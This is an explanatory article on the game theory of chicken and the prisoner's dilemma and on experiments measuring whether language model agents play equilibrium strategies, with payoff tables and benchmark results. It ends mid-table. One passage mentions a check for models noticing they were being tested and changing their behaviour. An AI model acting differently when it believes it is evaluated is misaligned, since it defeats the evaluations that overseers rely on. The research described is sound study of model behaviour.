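# Whether language model agents play equilibrium strategies in chicken and escalation games

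## Chicken, equilibrium and how a language model is made to play

Game theory is the study of choices whose outcome also depends on what other people choose. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* allows for outcomes that none of the players intended. In chicken, one of the field's standard games, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins, but if neither swerves they crash, which is the worst result for both. Cold War writers used the game as a model of nuclear crises. More recently, researchers have given this and many other games to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

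In these experiments, researchers make a language model into an agent by giving it a role, the rules and the history of play, and reading its text output as its move. They ask whether the agent, standing in for a decision-maker in a contest of threats, chooses as game theory says a rational player would. "Rational" here means only payoff-maximizing, the definition Singla (2022) gives in *Nash Equilibrium*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* discusses two separate questions: whether it makes sense to choose as the theory prescribes, and whether the theory predicts what people do. Experiments on language models mainly test whether the theory predicts what the models do, so a model that swerves more often than predicted has not necessarily chosen badly.

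### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In Singla's example, someone who gets a payoff of 10 from apples at breakfast and 5 from bananas should eat apples, whatever anyone else eats. In a game, payoffs also depend on the other players' choices, so the best move can change with them. A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. If everyone else drives on the left, for example, the best response is to drive on the left too.

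A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', meaning that no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. The definition does not determine which one players will follow, or guarantee that an equilibrium is good for anyone.

Some games have no equilibrium in fixed moves. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would rather have shown the other face. The only equilibrium is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players choose at random between moves with fixed probabilities. In this game, each player shows heads or tails with equal probability, which leaves the opponent no pattern to exploit.

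Theorists use backward induction to solve games in which players move in turn. They find the best move at the final decision, take it as given, and then do the same for each earlier decision until they reach the first (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003, *Game Theory*). *Games Through Time*, an online teaching page, gives the example of a newcomer deciding whether to enter a market. If the newcomer enters, the incumbent firm gets 1 from accommodating it and −1 from fighting it, so the incumbent accommodates. The newcomer can foresee this, so it enters, because entering is worth 2 and staying out is worth 0.

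The same game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the newcomer stays out because the incumbent would fight. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, since the newcomer avoids a fight and the incumbent never has to start one. But if the newcomer did enter, the incumbent would do better to give way. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point of the game onward, so it rules out threats like this, which nobody would carry out. A threat is credible if the threatener would prefer to carry it out when the other side ignored it.

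### The payoffs of chicken

The payoffs below define two versions of chicken, one with a mild crash and one with a severe crash. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Go straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 (mild) or −10, −10 (severe) |

In *Elements of Game Theory*, Georgiou (2015) gives a mechanical way to find pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. He marks the row player's highest payoff in each column and the column player's highest payoff in each row, and any cell with both marks is an equilibrium. In chicken, these are the two cells where one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium because either driver could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by going straight, and neither is the crash, since either driver would do better by swerving. Each driver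 prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and the rules don't specify who should yield.

There is also a mixed equilibrium. Call the payoff for going straight against a swerver T, for mutual swerving R, for swerving against someone who goes straight S, and for the crash P. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, swerving pays (1 − p)R + pS on average and going straight pays (1 − p)T + pP. A player has reason to randomise only when these two are equal, because otherwise the better move is simply the one to play. Setting them equal and solving for p gives:

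p = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P))

Compared with swerving, going straight gains a player T − R if the other swerves and loses them S − P if the other also goes straight. If each player independently goes straight with probability p, they crash in p² of plays.

| Crash payoff | Probability of going straight | Plays ending in a crash | Expected payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 44% | 1.67 |
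| −10 | 2/13 | 2.4% | 2.69 |

So in this equilibrium, making the crash worse leaves both drivers better off on average. A worse crash makes going straight less attractive to each driver, so the other must go straight less often to keep that driver indifferent between going straight and swerving. The drop in the number of crashes more than offsets the greater harm from each one.

The result depends on the players adjusting their strategies. If two drivers kept going straight two-thirds of the time after the crash payoff fell to −10, they would average −2.78 each. In the two pure equilibria nobody crashes, so the severity of the crash doesn't affect either driver's payoff.

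In a mixed equilibrium, a player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs, which is easy to get backwards. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) separates the effects of the two players' payoffs with a lopsided version of matching pennies, raising the row player's prize for one matching outcome from twice a base amount to eight times it. In equilibrium, the row player still chooses each move half the time. The column player, whose own prizes have not changed, cuts the probability of the move that would hand over the bigger prize from one half to one eighth. A row player who chases that prize is responding naturally but is not playing the equilibrium strategy.

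The equilibrium prediction also depends on the payoffs the researcher chooses. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in language model agents, includes a one-shot version of chicken under its other name, hawk-dove, with a prize worth 4 and a conflict cost of 6. Under the usual hawk-dove payoffs, the equilibrium probability of the aggressive move is then 2/3, the same as for the mild crash above. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which pairs loss-averse agents with AI agents, has a chicken game whose mixed equilibrium gives one of the moves a probability of nine-tenths. Readers can therefore learn very little from a report that a model went straight in 30% of rounds unless they also know the payoffs. That rate would be about twice the equilibrium rate with the severe crash and less than half of it with the mild one.

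### The prisoner's dilemma and the nuclear analogy

Chicken is similar enough to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect, that people confuse them. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Affonso calls canonical (*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 2026), players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. These are the payoffs of mild chicken with the lowest two swapped. The swap changes the best response to an aggressive opponent. In mild chicken, the best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve and get 1 instead of 0, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best response to a defector is to defect, for the same gain. Defecting is then better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, even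 though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma does not lead to cooperation if both players know when the game ends. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't influence the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Repeated chicken has no single predicted outcome, because its last round already has three equilibria. For example, two drivers could take turns going straight. Each would average 3, the same as if both always swerved, and they would be playing an equilibrium in every round.

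Brinkmanship is the practice of pushing a dispute towards war so that the other side backs down. Two nuclear powers in a confrontation rank the outcomes much as the drivers in chicken do. Each wants the other to concede, but would rather concede than fight a nuclear war. Bertrand Russell made the comparison to condemn both practices. Nuclear threats are puzzling because carrying one out would also bring the worst outcome on the side that made it. One way to make such a threat credible is to give up the freedom to back down. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has in effect moved first, and the other driver's best response is to swerve.

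The basic game reduces the sequence of moves in a real crisis to one simultaneous choice and leaves out accidents. Models of brinkmanship add a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. These models yield a critical risk, the highest probability of disaster at which standing firm is still at least as good as conceding. Rational deterrence theory, the family of models in which a challenger holds back when the expected loss from acting exceeds the expected gain, includes these games and many others.

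### How a trial runs

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) set out a procedure that Affonso later followed. The researchers put the payoff table into sentences, added a record of the rounds so far and a request for a move, and sent the text to the model. They then added the model's answer to the record for the next round. The model's weights don't change during play, so it can learn about its opponent only from this text.

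Affonso illustrates the format with round seven of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The rules give the number of rounds and the points for each combination of the two options, J and F. The history lists six rounds in which the model always chose J, while its opponent chose J four times and then F twice. The prompt ends with a request for this round's choice.

J and F are neutral labels that replace words like Cooperate and Defect, which could themselves influence a model's choice. Even so, models can favour a particular letter or whichever option comes first, so Affonso draws the letters at random from six pairs and shuffles the order of the options. Foster writes twelve versions of each prompt so that every letter stands for each move, and appears in each position, equally often.

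Researchers then have to turn the reply into a move. Akata and colleagues asked for a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Foster sometimes asked for the letter alone and sometimes told the model to reason first and then state its choice in a fixed sentence that a script can find. The same model can choose differently when it reasons at length than when it answers at once.

Temperature controls how much chance enters a language model's output. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then samples one. Low temperatures concentrate the sampling on the likeliest tokens, higher ones spread it out, and at zero the model always produces the likeliest token. A model that put 60% on the token for "swerve" would therefore swerve every time at temperature zero, and any variation across rounds would have to come from changes in the history. Raising the temperature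 makes choices more varied, but it does not necessarily bring them closer to the equilibrium mix. Foster found that it moved them towards one half, which is the equilibrium mix in only some games.

The opponent can be another model, a copy of the same model (self-play), or a program that follows a known rule (a fixed opponent). One such rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Results against fixed opponents are easy to interpret because the model's moves can be compared with the best response. For example, in a single round of chicken against a program that always goes straight, the best response is to swerve, and a model that goes straight scores lower than it could have.

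When a model plays chicken against itself, two copies that receive identical prompts at temperature zero should give identical answers, so they both swerve or both crash. The next round's prompts are then identical too, so the copies cannot reach either pure equilibrium unless something distinguishes them, such as different labels or a little randomness.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran longer matches and made several of these choices differently. Their main runs used meaningful names for the moves. In two of the four games, the rules also stated the equilibrium, so a model could have played it by following the text instead of working it out. They tested the prisoner's dilemma without that statement, and the results did not change.

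| Study | Models | Rounds per match | Temperature | Names of moves | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 10 | 0 | J and F | Models, copies, simple programs |
| Affonso | 25 models from seven developers | 10 in most games | 1 | Random letter pairs | Models, copies, fixed opponents |
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | Four open models, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 | 50 | 0.7 | Meaningful names in the main runs | Models and copies |
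| Foster | Six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 1 in the main results | Balanced letter pairs | An unnamed "other participant" |

Affonso's dataset is by far the broadest of these, with 38 games, two of them versions of chicken. It has less data on the strongest models than its size suggests, because nine frontier models played only against fixed opponents, with one trial per combination of game and opponent. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, with 51,906 in total but 54,560 for the other sixteen models alone. The paper describes the chicken games in words, without payoffs, so a reader cannot calculate from it how often an equilibrium player would go straight.

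All these designs assume a player who cares only about the payoffs, as game theory's prediction does, but a language model receives only sentences about points or dollars. Foster's prompt lists the earnings without telling the model to maximise them, and no money changes hands. When a model departs from equilibrium, it may have reasoned badly, or it may have produced the choice of a player with other aims, such as fairness, and the move alone doesn't show which.

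### Nash distance

To compare many matches, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use Nash distance, a single number for how far the observed frequencies of moves lie from the nearest Nash equilibrium. They calculate the share of rounds in which each player made each move, subtract the shares that the equilibrium prescribes, square the differences, add them up over both players and take the square root. If the game has several equilibria, they use the smallest result. A value of 0 means that the frequencies match an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma the maximum is 2, which two players reach by cooperating in every round, because all four shares are then off by 1 and the square root of 4 is 2.

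Frequencies don't record the order of play, which is a weakness of this measure. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report games of matching pennies in which one model won every round even though the distance from equilibrium frequencies was 0.00. A player can easily produce half-and-half frequencies by alternating, but an opponent who noticed the pattern could win every time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos advise reading a low distance only as a resemblance in frequencies.

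Pooling replies across prompts can also make a model that doesn't randomise appear to play the mixed equilibrium. In the symmetric version of Foster's game, Gemma 4, when it reasoned before answering, chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 of its replies as row player. Half the prompts listed one move first and half listed the other, so its pooled replies were split exactly evenly between the two moves, matching the equilibrium share of one half.

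In chicken, Nash distance can rate play that is not an equilibrium as closer to equilibrium than play that is. When the crash is severe, two drivers who always swerve have a Nash distance of 0.31, because the mixed equilibrium consists mostly of swerving. Yet either driver could gain 2 points in any round by going straight. Two drivers who take turns going straight are in equilibrium every round, but their distance is 0.69.

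A more direct test measures how much an opponent could gain by exploiting a model's habits. Foster splits the replies to each prompt into two halves, uses one half to pick the opponent's best fixed move, and calculates that move's payoff against the other half. Any gain over the opponent's equilibrium payoff measures the model's predictability. Picking and scoring the move on the same replies would make the opponent seem to profit from chance patterns.

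## Playing chicken: swerving, going straight and randomising

Most language models tested in the game of chicken swerve almost every time. When two such models play each other, they rarely crash, but each could have scored more by going straight.

### How often models swerve

Affonso's 38 games include an ordinary version of chicken and a high-stakes version with a worse payoff for crashing. Affonso measures risk-taking as the share of rounds in which a model chose the risky option, which in chicken means going straight. This share was below 9% for 20 of the 25 models.

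Affonso gives no payoffs for these two games, but the payoffs in the previous section can serve as a rough guide. With those, drivers in the mixed equilibrium go straight two-thirds of the time if the crash payoff is 0 and 15% of the time if it is −10. The crash payoff would have to be about −19 for that rate to fall to 9%.

A player who goes straight this rarely gives the opponent a reason to go straight. Suppose your opponent goes straight in 9% of rounds and a crash pays −10. Swerving earns you 2.82 on average and going straight earns you 3.65, so your best response is to go straight every time. If you also swerve in 91% of rounds, the same is true for your opponent. Near-constant swerving by both players is therefore not an equilibrium, and neither is constant swerving.

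Affonso's figure pools each model's rounds against all its opponents, so it is hard to tell how much swerving reduced each model's payoff. The best response to a fixed program depends on that program's rule, and Affonso doesn't give the rules of the four programs used in chicken. The paper also doesn't report results for the high-stakes version separately, so readers can't tell whether models go straight less often when the crash is worse, as the mixed equilibrium predicts.

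The swerving doesn't seem to come from a general willingness to cooperate. In Affonso's cooperation games, which include the prisoner's dilemma and games about contributing to a common pot, 15 of the 25 models cooperated less than 40% of the time. Only five of the 25 went straight in 9% or more of their rounds of chicken, so at least ten of those 15 swerved more than 91% of the time. Affonso suggests that training discourages extreme outputs. The experiment didn't test that explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the moves' neutral, single-letter labels.

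### Chicken told as a story

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used stories instead of bare payoffs in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They had GPT-5.1 match each risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository to one of six simple games, write the scenarios and filter out weak ones. Of the 1,535 scenarios that remained, 379 are games of chicken. Each scenario has a first-person account of about 300 words for each side, ending in a choice between two actions.

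In one scenario structured like chicken, the security chief of a payment company finds that someone has altered a ledger shared with a rival. If both companies report the breach, both pay fines and lose some revenue. If only one reports it, that company takes the blame and the other wins its customers. If both keep quiet, the errors may spread, and both could face catastrophic sanctions.

The researchers gave the two accounts separately to the same model and combined its answers into one outcome. They told the model nothing about who was deciding on the other side. The table's middle column shows the outcomes that are pure equilibria, and the last column shows the remaining outcomes.

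| Model | Both swerve | Only one swerves | Crash or unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
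| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Average | 77% | 13% | 10% |

The last column includes unreadable answers as well as crashes. Qwen3 30B in particular gave many of these answers, and leaving them out raises its score across all six games from 33% to 43%. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

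Each scenario has its own payoffs, but all are whole numbers from −10 to 10, which limits how rarely drivers can go straight in a mixed equilibrium. They do so least often when the crash is as bad as possible and winning adds as little as possible. A driver then gets 10 for going straight while the other swerves, 9 if both swerve, 8 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −10 for a crash. With these payoffs, drivers go straight one time in 19, or 5.3%. The first six models in the table went straight in at most about 4% of their moves, so they swerved more than any mixed equilibrium of these games allows. The models saw only the stories in this test, so the comparison assumes that the payoffs summarise them fairly.

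Averaging across models hides how far most of them were from equilibrium. Together, the 15 models went straight in at most 17% of moves, close to the equilibrium rate of 15% for a crash payoff of −10. Only Gemini 3 Pro was near that rate individually.

A model that habitually swerves scores worst against one that swerves less. Grok 4.1 Fast went straight in about 40% of its moves, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2 or 3%. If they met in the version of chicken with a −10 crash and chose independently at those rates, Grok would average 3.6 points and Claude 2.1. If Grok instead went straight every time, it would average about 4.6.

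Cobben and colleagues report that models reached the socially best outcome, the one with the highest total payoff, in 61% of all scenarios. In chicken, small differences in payoff often determine which outcome is best. Mutual swerving has the highest total in 61% of the chicken scenarios and ties with a one-sided outcome in 33%, while a one-sided outcome is better in 6%. When the researchers redrew the payoffs at random but kept each player's ranking of the outcomes, the best outcome in chicken changed in 67% of draws. Measuring how often each model swerved doesn't depend on the payoff totals, so swerve rates are the safer result to use.

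Three checks also give reason to trust the scenarios. An automatic check found that 378 of the 379 have the payoff order of chicken. Two members of the research team read 30 scenarios from the whole benchmark without seeing the payoffs, and they agreed on the game in 26. Another model searched the written reasoning for signs that a model had noticed it was being tested and changed its behaviour, and it flagged one of 478 chicken samples. However, Cobben and colleagues describe the model's role as advising a decision-maker, and a model may be more cautious when it advises than when it acts for itself.

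Neither study has a human baseline for chicken, so the experiments don't show whether models swerve more often than people do. Affonso quotes human results for the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, so readers can compare models with people in those games.

### Why models swerve

Results from the prisoner's dilemma count against the simplest explanation for mutual swerving, that the models are considerate. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma scenarios, DeepSeek V3.2 reached mutual cooperation in only 8% of cases, compared with 93% mutual swerving in chicken. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures are 18% and 95%. Some models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3 30B, are aggressive in both games.

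Results in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ even more when the stories are removed. Cobben and colleagues gave 14 of the models only a payoff table, with the moves labelled Action A and Action B. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by an average of 47 percentage points, while the share of best outcomes in chicken rose by 2 points. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 98% mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to none, but its score in chicken rose from 92% to 94%, so the moral weight of the story doesn't explain why it swerves.

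Removing the stories changed the average score in chicken only slightly, but some models' scores changed a lot. Grok 4.1 Fast's rose by 38 points, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell by 47. Llama's result is probably weak evidence about how it plays chicken. With bare payoffs, it always matched its copy in a game that rewards matching, and it never reached the best outcome in a game where one action is plainly better for both. Naming the same action every time would produce both results.

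The researchers also tried a version that kept the stories and added the payoffs. Equilibrium outcomes became 7.7 points more common and socially best outcomes 10.6 points less common. These averages combine chicken with the prisoner's dilemma, so they don't show how much of the change happened in chicken.

Ignorance of game theory also probably doesn't explain how the stronger models play. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 identified the type of game in 96% of cases and the equilibrium in 87%, across all the games.

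Avoiding the worst possible payoff doesn't explain all of the models' choices. A player who followed that rule would swerve in chicken and defect in the prisoner's dilemma, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it saw only payoffs. The same player would also choose the safe option in the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best if both take a risk, and a player who takes it alone gets the worst payoff. But given only the payoffs, both Claude models took the risk in 90% or more of the stag hunt games.

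Another possibility is that models swerve as a sensible response to doubt about the other driver. If the other driver seems equally likely to swerve or go straight, and the payoff for a crash is −10, swerving averages 2 and going straight averages −2.5. With a crash payoff of 0, going straight would be slightly better, at 2.5 against 2. If so, models should stop swerving once they become confident that the other driver will yield.

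An experiment by Cobben and colleagues, designed to promote cooperation, supports this. They told six models that the other side had either promised in a message to swerve or signed a binding contract to do so. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% with the message and to 38% with the contract. Going straight is the best response to a driver who will certainly swerve, and the contract gave the stronger assurance. The crashes happened because both copies received the same assurance but remained free to go straight. The result shows that models readily exploit a promised concession, but it is poor evidence about real contracts, which would have held both drivers to swerving.

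The models' written reasoning fits the same account. The researchers used a model to sort the reasoning of four models into categories, and arguments about preventing catastrophe appeared more often in chicken than in any other game. But written reasoning doesn't necessarily show what produced a choice, so the change in behaviour after the assurances is better evidence.

Models might also swerve because they expect the other player to choose as they do. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models' cooperation depended on the correlation between the players' choices, and they cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy of themselves.

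In chicken, a player who is sure that the other will make the same choice will swerve, because the only possible outcomes are mutual swerving and a crash. Even without certainty, swerving is better if the chance of a matching choice is above 57% when the crash payoff is 0, or above 24% when it is −10. Standard game theory rejects this reasoning when players choose independently, because one driver's decision can't cause the other's. The reasoning also explains the benchmark results only if models assume that their opponent is similar to them, since the scenarios gave them no information about the opponent.

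### Taking turns

In each of chicken's pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but nothing in a symmetric game determines who swerves. The table compares the ways two drivers could handle this when a crash has a payoff of −10.

| Pattern of play | Average payoff to each | Crashes | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always swerve | 3 | None | No |
| The same driver always goes straight | 5 and 1 | None | Yes |
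| They take turns going straight | 3 | None | Yes |
| Both randomise independently | 2.69 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Both follow a shared signal | 3 | None | Yes |

Two drivers who want to take turns can randomise to decide who goes straight first. If each goes straight with probability 2/13, there is a 26% chance in any round that exactly one does, and about a 95% chance that this happens at least once in ten rounds. After that, they could alternate, with the driver who yielded going straight next.

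Researchers have mostly studied turn-taking in a related game, Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. In Affonso's version, one option gives the first player 10 and the second 7, the other reverses these payoffs, and both players get nothing if they choose differently. Insisting on your own favourite is like going straight, and conceding is like swerving. Players who alternate between the two options average 8.5 each, while those who randomise according to the mixed equilibrium match only 48% of the time and average 4.1.

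Akata and colleagues found that language models did well in self-interested games such as the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games that required coordination. Their models included GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the finding is old for this field.

Newer models still have trouble coordinating when a game is played only once. In Cobben and colleagues' Battle of the Sexes scenarios, two copies of a model chose the same option in 47% of cases, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 68%, while GPT-5 Nano reached 23%. Pairing different models raised the average by 6 percentage points, and by 22 points for GPT-5.2. The researchers attribute this to two copies of a model each choosing the option that favours itself, a deadlock that a different partner can break.

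Much of Claude's success seems to have come from hints in the stories. Without them, Claude Opus 4.5's matching rate fell from 68% to 11%, far below what tossing a coin would achieve. Unlike a symmetric payoff table, a story can make one option stand out as the natural one to coordinate on.

Testing whether models take turns requires a repeated game. In Affonso's experiment, models played Battle of the Sexes repeatedly, and one of the fixed opponents alternated between the options, so a model that noticed the pattern could have matched it every round. But the paper reports coordination only as an average over six games, and the models' averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Some of those games are much easier to coordinate in, so we can't tell from the average whether the newer models learned to alternate.

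### Randomising

Players who meet only once or can't see the history can't take turns, but they can still randomise. To do so properly, a player must choose each move with the right frequency and be unpredictable. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's games of matching pennies showed that a player can have the right frequencies and still be predictable.

A predictable model can score below its equilibrium payoff in chicken even if it goes straight at the equilibrium rate. With a crash payoff of −10, the mixed equilibrium has each driver go straight in two rounds out of 13 on average. Suppose a model goes straight that often but on a fixed schedule, and its opponent works out the schedule. The opponent swerves in the two scheduled rounds and goes straight in the other 11, so they never crash. The opponent averages 4.38 points, and the model averages 1.62 instead of the 2.69 it would get in equilibrium.

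Affonso claims that models approximate the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies. The models played 20 rounds, and the paper measures how often the players' choices matched and how often a model took its preferred option. In equilibrium the choices match half the time, but they also match half the time if one player alternates between heads and tails while the other always shows heads. A better test would check whether a model's next move can be predicted from earlier moves.

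Cobben and colleagues provide some evidence that models don't randomise much when they see the same prompt again. They ran 13 models five times on each of 278 scenarios, with settings that allowed random variation in the output. On average, the most common outcome for a scenario occurred in 92% of runs. If two drivers were playing the mixed equilibrium with a −10 crash, the most common outcome, mutual swerving, would occur only 72% of the time. The comparison is rough because the 92% covers all six games, and in some of them a rational player should always make the same choice. But it suggests that when a model goes straight in some scenarios and swerves in others, it does so mainly because the scenarios differ.

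Randomising isn't always worthwhile, either. The equilibrium mix protects a player against an opponent who might exploit a pattern, but it doesn't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Many of the models in these experiments almost always swerve. Against a driver who always swerves, a player using the 2/13 mix averages 3.3 points, while one who always goes straight gets 5.

### Following a shared signal

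Drivers at a crossroads avoid the problem by obeying a traffic light. In the general version, which game theorists call a correlated equilibrium, a device picks a combination of moves at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately shows each player which move to make. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

In chicken with a −10 crash, suppose the device never picks the crash and picks each of the other three outcomes with probability 1/3: both drivers swerve, only the first goes straight, or only the second goes straight.

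| Your instruction | The other driver's instruction | Average payoff if you obey | Average payoff if you disobey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Swerve or go straight, equally likely | 2 | −2.5 |
| Go straight | Swerve | 5 | 3 |

Obeying is better in both cases. Each driver gets 3, 5 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 3, compared with 2.69 when they randomise separately. The signal helps because it rules out the crash and leaves a driver who is told to swerve unsure what the other will do.

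That uncertainty has to be large enough. If the device picked mutual swerving more than 11/15 of the time, a driver told to swerve would be confident enough that the other was swerving too, and would go straight. The crash also has to be bad enough. If it were worth 0, a driver told to swerve would disobey the signal with equal probabilities, because going straight would average 2.5 and swerving only 2.

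Cobben and colleagues tested something like such a device. They describe a trusted mediator who gives both players private, correlated recommendations from a known source of randomness. But their prompts gave no probabilities and told the model that a respected mediator had recommended a particular action, which in chicken was generally to swerve. If both drivers knew that the mediator always recommended swerving, either could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by going straight while the other swerved, so the arrangement isn't a correlated equilibrium.

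Even so, the mediator raised the share of socially best outcomes across the six games by 31 points, more than any other measure the researchers tried. The models may have followed the advice because of how the prompts presented it. One version described the recommended approach as the best balance between the organisation's interests and stability. To test for correlated equilibrium, researchers would have to explain the probabilities to both models and then see whether a model told to swerve does so, knowing that the other may have been told to go straight.

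## Retaliation, forgiveness and the last round

Players who meet repeatedly can reward or punish each other for earlier moves, but only while some rounds remain. Game theory's predictions for the prisoner's dilemma therefore depend heavily on whether the players know which round is the last. If they do, the theory predicts that they will never cooperate. Yet several language models cooperate for most of a match with a known end, and some Claude models cooperate more than half the time in the last round. Knowing when the game ends also matters in simulated nuclear crises with deadlines.

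### How a known end unravels cooperation

Suppose two players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). Both defect in round ten, so cooperating in round nine can't win any cooperation in return, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Each player earns 10 points, a third of the 30 they would each earn if both always cooperated.

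Each step back needs a further assumption. A player only has to want points to defect in round ten. In round nine, they must also believe that the other player wants points. In round eight, they must also believe that the other player believes this about them. By round one, there are nine layers of belief. Theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

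The argument applies when both players reason this way. Against a fixed opponent, constant defection can be a poor strategy, as these ten-round totals show.

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defect in round ten | 32 | 32 | 9 |

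A model that cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 32, the highest possible payoff against that strategy, even though two perfectly rational players would never cooperate with each other.

### Doubt about the other player

People often cooperate for at least part of a match with a known end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that two rational, self-interested players could do the same if one of them thought there was a small chance that the other could only play tit-for-tat.

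Because of this doubt, the second player can test the first by cooperating until the first player defects and defecting from then on. Compared with constant mutual defection, this strategy earns 2 extra points per round against a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 point in total against a selfish one. If the chance of tit-for-tat is 10%, the strategy has a higher expected score than constant defection when five or more rounds remain.

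A selfish first player has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. Defecting would reveal that they are selfish, and the unravelling argument would then apply to every remaining round. Suppose three rounds remain and the second player will cooperate until the first defects. Defecting at once earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, while cooperating once and then defecting earns 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't grow with the length of the match. They scaled the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. If we set aside equilibria that are worse for both players than some other equilibrium, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ rounds remain. Here a is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, b is the payoff for cooperating against a defector, and δ is the chance that a player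 is playing tit-for-tat.

With the payoffs above, a is 2 and b is −0.5, so a 10% chance of tit-for-tat gives a limit of 63 rounds. In a 1,000-round match, the players would cooperate for at least the first 937. In the ten-round matches that researchers often give language models, the formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation. Cooperation could still be rational in these matches, because the limit can be higher than the number of rounds in which players would defect. For one set of payoffs, it allows defection in the last ten rounds even when δ is 1, although players should then defect only in the last round.

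Cooperation can survive even if the second player knows that the first is selfish, as long as the first isn't sure that the second knows. The first keeps pretending not to be selfish, and the second pretends to believe it, because both gain from cooperating. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is also enough to make cooperation possible.

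Kreps and colleagues also considered players who suspect that their opponent prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation until near the end is an equilibrium only if both players suspect this, and constant defection is then an equilibrium too. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly with human players and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

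### Why chicken doesn't unravel

Cooperation unravels in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the last round has only one equilibrium. Both players will defect in that round whatever happened earlier, so neither can credibly promise a reward or threaten a punishment. The last round of chicken has several equilibria, including one that gives a driver 5 points and another that gives the same driver 1, so the players can let their earlier behaviour determine which one they play.

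Three rounds are enough to sustain some mutual swerving. The table compares two cases. In the first, both drivers follow a plan to swerve and then take turns going straight. In the second, the first driver breaks that plan at the start. Each cell lists the first driver's payoff first.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
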